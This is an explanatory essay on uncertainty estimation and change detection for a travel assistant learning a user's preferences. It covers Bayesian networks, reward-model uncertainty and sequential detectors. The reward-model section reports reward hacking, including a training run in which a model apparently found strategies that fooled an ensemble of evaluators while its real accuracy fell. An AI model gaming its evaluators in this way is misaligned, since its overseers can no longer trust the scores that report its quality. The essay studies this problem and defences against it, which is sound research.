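A neural network can learn its own features, so it might detect that a flight is unusual without anyone listing departure time as a feature. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over its connection weights instead of a single value for each. If networks drawn from this posterior make similar predictions on familiar inputs but different predictions on unfamiliar ones, their disagreement will flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data.

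But Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, point out that Bayesian inference does not guarantee this disagreement. Suppose only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere. Data from one small region are then enough to identify the correct one, which removes the uncertainty everywhere, including where there are no data.

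Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so the researchers also tested networks directly. Exact inference is intractable in an ordinary network, so a poor result could have come from approximating the posterior. To avoid the approximation, they studied infinitely wide networks, which under a suitable prior become Gaussian processes and allow exact inference. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how closely a function's values at any two inputs are related.

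The travel example shows how much the kernel matters. The linear model is a Gaussian process in which prices far apart are still closely related, which is why 10,000 ratings near the usual price made it confident about a flight €900 dearer. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel instead makes the relationship fade with distance:

kernel = exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × length²))

With a length scale of €100, the standard deviation for the €900 flight stays at its prior value of 1.0 no matter how many ratings the assistant collects near the usual price. Both models apply Bayes' rule exactly to the same ratings and differ only in the prior over functions, which determines how ratings at one price affect predictions at another.

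On a small problem with two clusters of data, Henning and colleagues found that uncertainty under an RBF kernel was low near the data and high elsewhere. Uncertainty followed the data much less closely in infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Finite networks behaved similarly when the researchers sampled their posteriors with an accurate but slow method.

In a follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) showed that choosing different units can make a network behave more like the RBF model. They also tested a ReLU network on images of handwritten digits. Its prediction was much wider for the most uncertain digit in the test set than for the least uncertain picture of clothing, a kind of image it had not been trained on. These are the two extremes, so they show only that no uncertainty threshold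 perfectly separates digits from clothing.

They argue that it may be undesirable to make a network unsure about everything unfamiliar. For data with a repeating pattern, a kernel with repetition built in had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. This seems right to me for preferences too. If every extra €100 matters equally to the user, the linear model's confidence about the €900 flight is justified, and an assistant that ignored this would ask her needless questions.

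Both papers assume that the network can represent the correct function. In *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when it can't. They trained a Bayesian neural network on data with two likely outcomes for each input, but had it predict a single bell curve of fixed width. The network learned the average of the two outcomes, and its uncertainty about its parameters vanished on familiar inputs. A travel assistant could similarly become confident that a user who flies at either 7 a.m. or 9 p.m. wants to leave at 2 p.m.

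### Better results with small training sets

These findings rule out a guarantee, but Bayesian networks can still be useful in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images, which is closer than most image experiments to the limited data an assistant has about a new user. They tested whether uncertainty distinguished familiar images from four unfamiliar collections. The table gives the average chance that a random unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

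| Measure of uncertainty | Digits, 1,000 training images | Photographs, 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network's prediction | 73% | 90% |
| Entropy of a Bayesian network's prediction | 92% | 91% |
| Mutual information in the Bayesian network | 90% | 69% |

For digits, both Bayesian measures were much better than the ordinary one at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A threshold that flagged 95% of unfamiliar images would also have flagged about 30% of familiar ones with Bayesian entropy, and 74% with ordinary entropy. Some of the gain may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier, since it was also more accurate on familiar digits (95% compared with 88%).

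For photographs, the Bayesian advantage almost disappeared, and mutual information did badly. The second result matters because mutual information measures only uncertainty about the parameters, while entropy also includes noise. Raina and Schmah attribute the failure to the prior, which was a single bell curve for each weight in the photograph network and a mixture of two in the digit network. Their explanation fits the theory, but the photograph experiment also used a different network with pretrained weights, so the comparison does not isolate the prior's effect.

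*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to this whole approach. It argues that an input can produce an unconfident prediction or an unusual internal representation without coming from a different distribution, and the reverse, so methods based on either have errors that cannot be removed. A network trained only on familiar data also cannot learn which features would reveal an unfamiliar input. If departure time did not help predict past choices, the network may have learned to discard it, in which case overnight flights will again look ordinary.

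### What language-model assistants represent

A language model has no explicit list of preference weights unless its designers add one. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. In *BayesBench* (2026), models had to infer a user's type from ratings of anonymised items. Larger models gave more probability to the correct type as ratings accumulated, though less than Bayes' rule would. They did not reliably use what they had inferred to predict further ratings accurately.

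Training can bring a model closer to Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined a model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant. It made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the users' true choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read beliefs about the preference weights from the middle layers of both models. When they altered those beliefs, the first model's recommendations tended to change as Bayes' rule implied, while the second model's matched Bayes' rule only slightly more often than chance.

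These beliefs concern θ only. The researchers set β themselves when they convert an ideal belief into choice probabilities, and chose β = 4 for one comparison because the language models were more decisive than the ideal assistant. The film recommender in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* learns only the weights and fixes the temperature at 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model for a probability distribution over the user's preference about each feature of a flight, but don't ask how consistently she chooses.

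Reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, usually keep even less. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version as a language model that outputs one number per answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets the scale of the noise in people's choices, and therefore β, to 1 for simplicity. Some reward models predict a separate noise level for each answer, but each noise level is a single estimate.

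Unlike the quadcopter and the robot arm, none of these systems keeps a posterior over β, so they cannot use its width to detect a wrong user model. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a full posterior over a language model's parameters infeasible for realistic systems. They propose a separate Bayesian controller that tracks a few task-relevant quantities and decides when to ask or act. Such a controller could also track β. They acknowledge that the controller's model of the evidence could be wrong, and that it might treat related messages as independent, as the travel assistant did with habitual answers.

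### Uncertainty in reward models

Researchers have several ways of adding uncertainty to a reward model. One is to train an ensemble of models and measure how much their scores differ. Another is to keep a posterior over only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares these methods. In its version of the second,

SD of the score = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

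where z contains the features of the answer and H grows with the differences between the answers in the training pairs. This is the same calculation as in the two-feature example. To save computation, the researchers also drop a term that depends on the current estimates, so H contains no information about which answers people preferred. If half of the labellers reversed their preferences, the scores would change but their standard deviations would not.

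The paper reports results for models trained on three collections of preferences and tested on a separate benchmark. No method was consistently best. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be overconfident, which limited the benefit of size. The paper does not test whether the uncertainty stays useful while a chatbot is trained against the reward model.

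Such training creates its own covariate shift, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highly and its answers drift away from those people compared. This can lead to reward hacking, where scores rise without any real improvement. A common defence subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = average score − penalty × variance

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive this rule for bell-shaped uncertainty, but stress that it helps only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty. An ensemble of five models estimates that variance with a typical error of about 71%.

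In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using the width of a predicted range. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and they adjust the range on held-out data until it contains the right proportion of true scores. Answers with wide ranges then have less influence on training. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and an ordinary reward model gives a long, heavily formatted answer 20 points and a concise, useful one 8. Training would then reward the first answer and penalise the second, because the average score for the group of answers is 9.

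Pan and colleagues report better calibration and less reward hacking on three datasets, so the width of a range can be useful during training. But their coverage guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, which holds less well as the chatbot's answers change. The ranges also reflect variation in the training scores, so a wide range may mean that an answer is hard to judge rather than unfamiliar.

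Ensembles have a more basic weakness if their members make the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the members often start from the same base model, so their errors may be correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

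variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) ÷ J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) ÷ J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their average, once any constant differences between judges are removed. For five judges with σ = 1, the square roots are:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average score | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
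| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The judges' average score becomes less accurate down the table, while the judges agree more. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore be least likely to go off in the last row, where the error is largest. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers makes shared errors more dangerous, because an answer that all the judges overrate is likely to be picked.

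*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a training run in which this seems to have happened. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and used an ensemble of language models to evaluate its answers. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model appeared to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. The experiment tested average scores, so it does not show how a penalty for disagreement would have performed.

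Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding the same amount to every judge's error and subtracting it from the answer's true quality leaves all the scores unchanged. Five travel assistants trained without departure times could agree perfectly, and wrongly, that a user will like an overnight flight. Outside evidence, such as her rating after the trip, is needed to expose the mistake. But that rating will be noisy, and its noise looks just like an error that all five assistants share. Afrin and Shihab show that a second measure of quality can separate the two, as long as its errors are unrelated to those of the first measure and of the assistants.

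## Detecting a change in the user over time

A posterior over fixed parameters ignores the order of the user's choices, so it is the same for a user who changed halfway through and for one who was inconsistent all along. Suppose the travel assistant has seen a user make 500 choices between flights that differ in utility by 1, and she picked the higher-rated flight 476 times. The posterior for β is centred at 2.99 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Then she has a baby and starts choosing by departure time alone, which is unrelated to price and duration. She picks the higher-rated flight in 50 of her next 100 choices.

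The posterior from all 600 choices is centred at 1.96 with a standard deviation of 0.12. It has narrowed around a value that fits neither period. At β = 1.96 she would pick the higher-rated flight 88% of the time, but she did so 95% of the time before the baby and 50% afterwards. An alarm for low β would be slow here too. With a threshold of β = 1, it would not go off until she had made about 480 choices after the baby.

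### CUSUM

Detectors that take the choices in order can be much faster. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It scores each choice by comparing two explanations, here an unchanged user with β = 3 and a changed one with β = 0:

score = log(probability of the choice at β = 0 ÷ probability of the choice at β = 3)

running total = score + the larger of the previous total and 0

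A lower-rated pick scores +2.36 and a higher-rated pick scores −0.64. While β is 3, each choice lowers the total by 0.50 on average, but the total stays near zero because the formula resets negative totals to zero. Once she picks at random, the total rises by an average of 0.86 per choice. If the threshold is log 1000, or about 6.9, the alarm goes off roughly eight choices after the change. By then, the pooled posterior is still centred near 2.84, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.21 to 0.19.

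The threshold of log 1000 comes with a guarantee about false alarms, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a proof that fits on one line. It is easiest to follow as a series of bets. Before every choice, a gambler stakes a new €1 against the claim that β = 3. A lower-rated pick multiplies everything staked so far by 10.5, and a higher-rated pick multiplies it by 0.52. If β really is 3, these factors average exactly 1, so the bets are fair, and after n choices the gambler holds €n on average. The CUSUM total is the logarithm of the best single bet, which cannot exceed the whole holding. An alarm that waits for €1,000 therefore takes at least 1,000 choices on average when nothing has changed. (In this example, the true average is more than 5,000.)

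*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that an average can hide early false alarms. The same betting argument shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first m choices is at most m ÷ 1,000, or 10% for a user who makes 100 choices.

The designers had to guess what a changed user would look like, and the delay depends heavily on that guess.

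| Change in β, from 3 | How often she then picks the higher-rated flight | Average number of choices before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| To −3 (her ranking reverses) | 5% | 3 |
| To 0 | 50% | 8 |
| To 1 | 73% | 25 |
| To 2 | 88% | 250 |
| To 5 | 99% | Millions |

The average score is positive only if she picks the higher-rated flight less than 78.5% of the time, so the detector rarely catches milder changes. The fourth row also describes a user whose β was 2 from the start. She would set off a false alarm about every 250 choices, which is more often than the guarantee allows, because it assumed that β was 3. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas make this criticism of likelihood-ratio monitors in general.

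Covariate shift alone does not trigger the alarm if the user model is right, because the assistant can recompute both probabilities for whatever flights the user sees. But suppose a new route makes the higher-rated flight an overnight one in half of the pairs shown to the user who has always refused overnight flights. She now picks the higher-rated flight 48% of the time, and the alarm goes off after about eight choices even though she has not changed.

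### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues generalise the betting argument so that designers do not need to know exactly how the user behaved before the change. They need a multiplier for each choice that averages at most 1 under every kind of behaviour they are willing to call normal. Suppose they are willing to tolerate any user who picks the lower-rated flight up to 12% of the time, which includes every β of 2 or more. They can use

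multiplier = 0.50 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 4.2 for a lower-rated pick, and 0.50 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.57 for a higher-rated one

and combine the multipliers in either of two ways:

CUSUM: M = multiplier × the larger of the previous M and 1

Shiryaev–Roberts: M = multiplier × (previous M + 1)

Both versions of M are e-detectors. If her error rate never exceeds the tolerated 12%, an alarm at M = 1,000 again takes at least 1,000 choices on average, even if the rate varies from trip to trip and her choices are not independent. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version never goes off later than CUSUM.

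The price is a longer delay. For a single multiplier matched to the change,

average delay ≈ log(threshold) ÷ Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old

The divergence is 0.86 when the old behaviour is β = 3 and 0.43 when it is the 12% limit, so the delay doubles from about 8 choices to 16. If the designers don't know what the new rate will be, they can average several e-detectors, each suited to a different rate, and keep the same guarantee.

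Shin and colleagues tried this on eight seasons of wins and losses by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They treated a win probability of up to 49% as normal and looked for a rise to 51% or more. They averaged 69 e-detectors and set the alarm threshold at 1,000. The alarm went off during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. Each game gave a yes-or-no result, like a choice between two flights, but a full season has 82 games. Someone who books ten trips a year would take most of a year to make even eight choices.

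An e-detector that tracks only how often the user picks the lower-rated flight also reacts to covariate shift. If she starts seeing pairs of flights that differ in utility by only 0.2, she picks the lower-rated one 35% of the time at β = 3, and the detector soon raises an alarm.

### Conformal test martingales

Some detectors need no model of normal behaviour at all. They assume only that, without a change, the observations are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The designers choose a score for how strange each observation looks, such as 1 for a lower-rated pick and 0 for a higher-rated one. Each new choice then gets a conformal p-value,

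p = (number of choices with a higher score + u × number with the same score) ÷ number of choices

where the counts include the new choice and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the choices are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. After the baby, about half of them fall in the lowest few per cent, because lower-rated picks used to be rare.

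A conformal test martingale is the running product of bets against the p-values being evenly spread between 0 and 1. For example, each p-value p could multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if nothing has changed and more if small p-values become common. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses Ville's inequality to bound the chance that a stake of €1 ever reaches €C, which is at most 1/C under exchangeability. This guarantee is stricter than a limit on the average time to a false alarm because it holds however many choices are observed.

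The bets must depend only on the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale that uses the full data sequence is almost surely constant under exchangeability, so it could never raise an alarm.

After a long period without a change, these martingales are slow to detect one. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses them to decide when to retrain a prediction model, observes that they lose capital when the data are exchangeable. With the simple bet above, a stake of €1 typically shrinks to about a ten-billionth of a euro over the first 500 choices. If the user then changed, the stake would take more than 200 further choices to reach €1,000, while a bet started on the day of the change would take about 45.

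Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard method's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They instead start a new bet at every observation and combine the bets, as CUSUM does. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of that time, and they prove that no method can do better in the long run. In simulations where the average of a bell curve shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, the new method detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

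A martingale on flights and choices together can respond to covariate shift or preference change, depending on the score, and its alarm does not say which occurred. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run two martingales side by side to separate them. One looks only at the inputs, here the flights on offer. The other looks at how well a model predicts the outcomes, here her choices. When the first detects a shift, the second starts to weight old observations by how common such flights have become:

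weight of an old observation ∝ estimated frequency of its flights now ÷ estimated frequency before

If this weighting accounts for the shift, the second martingale doesn't raise an alarm. An alarm from both martingales suggests a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. An alarm from the second alone suggests that the way outcomes depend on inputs has changed, which for the travel assistant means that the user's preferences have changed.

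Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tables of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the method needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, respectively, to detect it. A rival method that tracked prediction errors directly needed 537, 603 and 803. A delay of 116 observations is short for a hospital, but few travellers make that many choices.

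The diagnosis can also be wrong. If the user changes jobs, and both her routes and her priorities change, both martingales raise an alarm, and the method attributes the change only to her routes. If the assistant doesn't record departure times, a new timetable with many overnight flights doesn't change the recorded inputs, so a user who has always refused such flights seems to have changed her preferences.

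A strong habit can also cause a false alarm, because choices that depend on her most recent ones are not exchangeable. The first versions of *WATCH* omitted a related condition. Prinster and colleagues later found a three-observation counterexample to their main theorem, and added the assumption that each new observation does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The correction does not affect their experiments.

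### Two-sample tests

The most direct way to detect a change is to compare the user's recent choices with older ones. If the user picked the higher-rated flight in 476 of 500 older choices and 10 of the latest 20, the gap between the rates is about 8 standard errors. The assistant could also fit β separately to the older and recent choices. With 100 choices made since the change, the two estimates are 2.99 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.20, so they differ by about ten times the standard deviation of the difference. The posterior widths help the assistant judge the size of that gap, but neither width reveals the change by itself.

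Kernel two-sample tests look for any difference between two batches, not just a difference in one rate. They measure how similar each pair of observations is and compute

discrepancy = average similarity within the recent batch + average similarity within the older batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

With a suitable measure of similarity, the underlying discrepancy is zero only if both batches come from the same distribution. A test based on this discrepancy detects covariate shift when applied to the flights alone, and detects either covariate shift or a preference change when applied to flights and choices together. To isolate a preference change, the assistant has to compare choices between similar flights, which requires enough similar flights in both periods. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add that comparing every pair of observations can be slow when data keep arriving.

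Repeating an ordinary test as choices come in also makes false alarms more likely. If someone runs a test with a 5% error rate after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far, they get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% if they never stop. Shin and colleagues avoid this by turning sequential two-sample tests into e-detectors. The travel assistant could pair each new choice with an unused older one and bet that the two come from different distributions.

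### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Bayes' rule can handle change as well, if the model includes it. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. When a new choice arrives, each run either continues or ends:

P(run continues) ∝ previous probability × predicted probability of the choice × (1 − H)

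P(new run starts) ∝ sum over all runs of previous probability × predicted probability of the choice × H

H is the probability of a change at each step. The method assumes that changes are abrupt, that parameters are fixed and choices are independent within a run, and that the parameters after a change are independent of those before it. The computation per choice grows with the number of possible runs, but dropping very improbable runs keeps it manageable.

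Suppose the designers set H to 1/250, a value Adams and MacKay used for oil-well measurements and share prices. Suppose they also treat every rate of picking the higher-rated option as equally likely after a change. If the user picks the higher-rated option in four of the first eight choices after the change, a change at that point is about as probable as no change. If the user picks it in six of the first 12, a change at that point is 19 times as probable as no change.

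Here the posterior for β does get wider after a change. If we consider only those two possibilities, its standard deviation is about 1.5 after eight changed choices, seven times its earlier value, because β might be near 3 or near 0. Adams and MacKay likewise saw predictions become less certain just after a change, when the model has little relevant data left. So a wide posterior can warn of a change if the designers built the possibility of change into the model. The warning is temporary, since the standard deviation is back to about 0.2 after 100 changed choices. By then the posterior strongly favors her choices being random with respect to price and duration, and it still gives no indication that she cares about departure time.

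*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) reports that the standard version of this method finds many false changes when the data contain outliers. (The β in that title is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) CUSUM has the same weakness. If two flights differ in utility by 5, a user with β = 3 picks the worse one with a probability of about 0.0000003. That choice scores +14.3, so a single accidental tap sets off the alarm.

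Robust versions replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) uses a generalised posterior,

generalised posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω × number of observations × average loss)

which is the ordinary posterior if ω is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. That loss has no upper limit. With a loss that levels off, a very improbable choice counts as little more than a mildly improbable one, so a change has to show up in several choices before the method reacts.

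The table compares what these methods respond to in the flight example.

| Method | Covariate shift | Preference change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Only if the user model is wrong about the new flights | If it resembles the change the designers expected | Accurate model of earlier choices |
| E-detector on the rate of lower-rated picks | If the rate rises | If the rate rises | Upper limit on the normal rate |
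| Bayesian changepoint detection on the same rate | If the rate changes | If the rate changes | Prior for new rates and frequency of changes |
| Conformal martingale on flights only | Yes | No | Stored flights, no choices |
| Both martingales of *WATCH* | Yes | Yes, and distinguishes it if only one has changed | Probably hundreds of past choices |
| Kernel test on flights and choices | Yes | Yes | Enough recent choices to form a batch |

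### Letting β drift

People also change gradually, with no single moment to detect. Instead of raising an alarm, an assistant can keep adapting by discounting old evidence. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do this for a self-driving car that predicts what other drivers will do. The car keeps probabilities for a low and a high β, and before each new observation it mixes a little of its starting belief back in:

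belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief

Like the quadcopter, the car widens its predictions when β is low. In one simulated scene, another car made an unexpected U-turn. The version that tracked β detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than the version that didn't, and stopped in time.

The travel example shows how much a small ε matters. Suppose the assistant considers only β = 0 and β = 3, starting from even odds. With no mixing, the odds for β = 3 are about e²⁵⁰ to 1 after her first 500 choices, and it takes about 290 random choices to bring them back to even. With ε = 0.02, the probability of β = 0 never stays far below 1%. If her new choices alternate between lower-rated and higher-rated options, starting with a lower-rated one, this probability reaches 88% after five choices. But a single careless pick by an unchanged user also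 raises it from 1% to 18%.

Lu and colleagues, whose robot navigated among several people, also say that β and a person's goal can change over time. However, the update formula they give has no such mixing step, so on its own it never discounts old evidence.

Another common method multiplies the weight of every old choice by a constant slightly below 1 each time the user makes a new one. With a constant of 0.98, the posterior never rests on the equivalent of more than 50 choices. For a user with β = 3, the standard deviation stays at about 0.67 even if she never changes. If she starts to pick at random, the standard deviation falls to 0.28, because choices are more informative about β when β is low. Discounting keeps the posterior's location up to date, but the posterior still narrows after this change when it should widen.

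### How long learning can take

Without discounting, the first 500 choices act as a strong and mistaken prior for everything that follows. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to calculate how long a robot needs to overcome such a prior. The method treats the robot's learning rule as a dynamical system, in which the robot's belief is the state and the person's actions change it. Working backwards from the desired beliefs, the method finds the sequences of actions that lead the robot to them soonest (the best case) and latest (the worst case).

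With two values of β and no discounting, the best case for the travel assistant is that the user picks the lower-rated flight every time. Each such pick multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0 by 10.5. Reaching 90% confidence takes one pick from even odds, three from a 1% starting probability, and 108 after the 500 earlier choices. In the worst case the assistant never learns, because a user who picks at random could keep picking the higher-rated flight by chance. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid such cases by excluding actions that would be too improbable for someone with the given goal.

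They applied the worst-case learning time to a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming car either turns or goes straight. To save time, the self-driving car can plan for both possibilities at first and commit to one later, when it should be able to tell which is right. In simulations, they compared committing after a rule-of-thumb 0.33 seconds with waiting for the worst-case learning time. The table gives the average smallest gap between the cars, where a negative number means a collision.

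| The car's prior about the other driver | Rule-of-thumb time | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 m | 0.58 m |
| Uniform | −0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Incorrect | −1.55 m | 0.54 m |

With the worst-case time, the average gap hardly depended on the prior, although it varied a lot between runs. The car was still less efficient with a wrong prior, ending 5.3 metres from its goal on average, compared with 2.3 metres with a correct one. A car that guarded against both possibilities throughout ended 6.9 metres away.

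Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated how quickly a robot could discover that its model of a pedestrian was wrong. The robot considered β = 0 and β = 1, and they calculated the earliest moment it could be 90% sure that β = 0. This took longer if the robot started out confident in its model. From a uniform prior, it took 0.9 seconds if the person stood in the open, where she could walk directly away from the door the robot expected her to head for. It took 2.7 seconds in a cramped corner, because every available step fitted both values of β fairly well. These times are lower limits, since they assume the person moves in whatever way reveals the error fastest. Similarly, an assistant that shows uninformative pairs of flights cannot learn quickly about a change in the user, whatever the user does.

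### Watching and probing

All of these methods depend on observing the user's choices. An assistant with a narrow posterior may stop asking and book by itself, which leaves it with no new choices to test its model against. Some differences between users cannot be detected from their choices, however many the assistant observes.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for users who misremember their experiences. Suppose the user repeatedly chooses between airlines and learns from how each flight went, but remembers some bad flights as good ones. If she remembers a fraction u of good flights and a fraction v of bad flights as good, then

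apparent share of good flights = u × true share + v × (1 − true share)

Suppose an airline runs good flights 60% of the time, and a user remembers every good flight correctly but remembers a third of the bad ones as good. To her, 73% of the flights seem good. She behaves exactly like a user with a perfect memory whose airline runs good flights 73% of the time. An observer who sees only a user's choices can never tell the two apart, because every sequence of choices is equally probable for both.

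In simulations with up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers distinguished biased users from unbiased ones with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. An observer who also saw how the flights went could tell them apart. For the travel assistant, a detector may therefore pick up a change without identifying its cause. If the user begins to forget delays, her choices shift just as they would if the airline became more punctual, and only the airline's records could show which had happened.

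Biechy and colleagues then show that an observer can identify some biased users by making an option fail repeatedly. They consider confirmation bias, in which a person who already believes an option is good tends to dismiss bad experiences with it. An unbiased user gives up on the failing option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Forcing the user to stay with the failing option separated the two types almost completely after 16 rounds. Letting the user choose freely took 27 rounds but put unbiased users through fewer forced failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

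Biechy and colleagues prove that watching alone cannot identify a fixed memory error, but their successful probe was for confirmation bias. The paper therefore doesn't show that probing succeeds where watching provably fails. Whether watching alone could identify confirmation bias remains open. The paper also proves that forced failures reveal nothing about a fixed error in which the user never remembers a bad flight as good. The users were simulated, and the observer knew in advance which form the bias would take.

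Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and drive some away, and that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. If a travel assistant's designers suspect that departure time has begun to matter to its user, the assistant can test this more gently by showing her pairs of real flights with the same price and duration, one by day and one overnight. Under its model she is equally likely to pick either flight, so the probability of five daytime picks in a row is only about 3%. At ten bookings a year, collecting five picks would take six months if the assistant waited for actual trips. It could instead ask about all five pairs in one sitting as hypothetical questions, although her answers might differ from what she does when she is paying.
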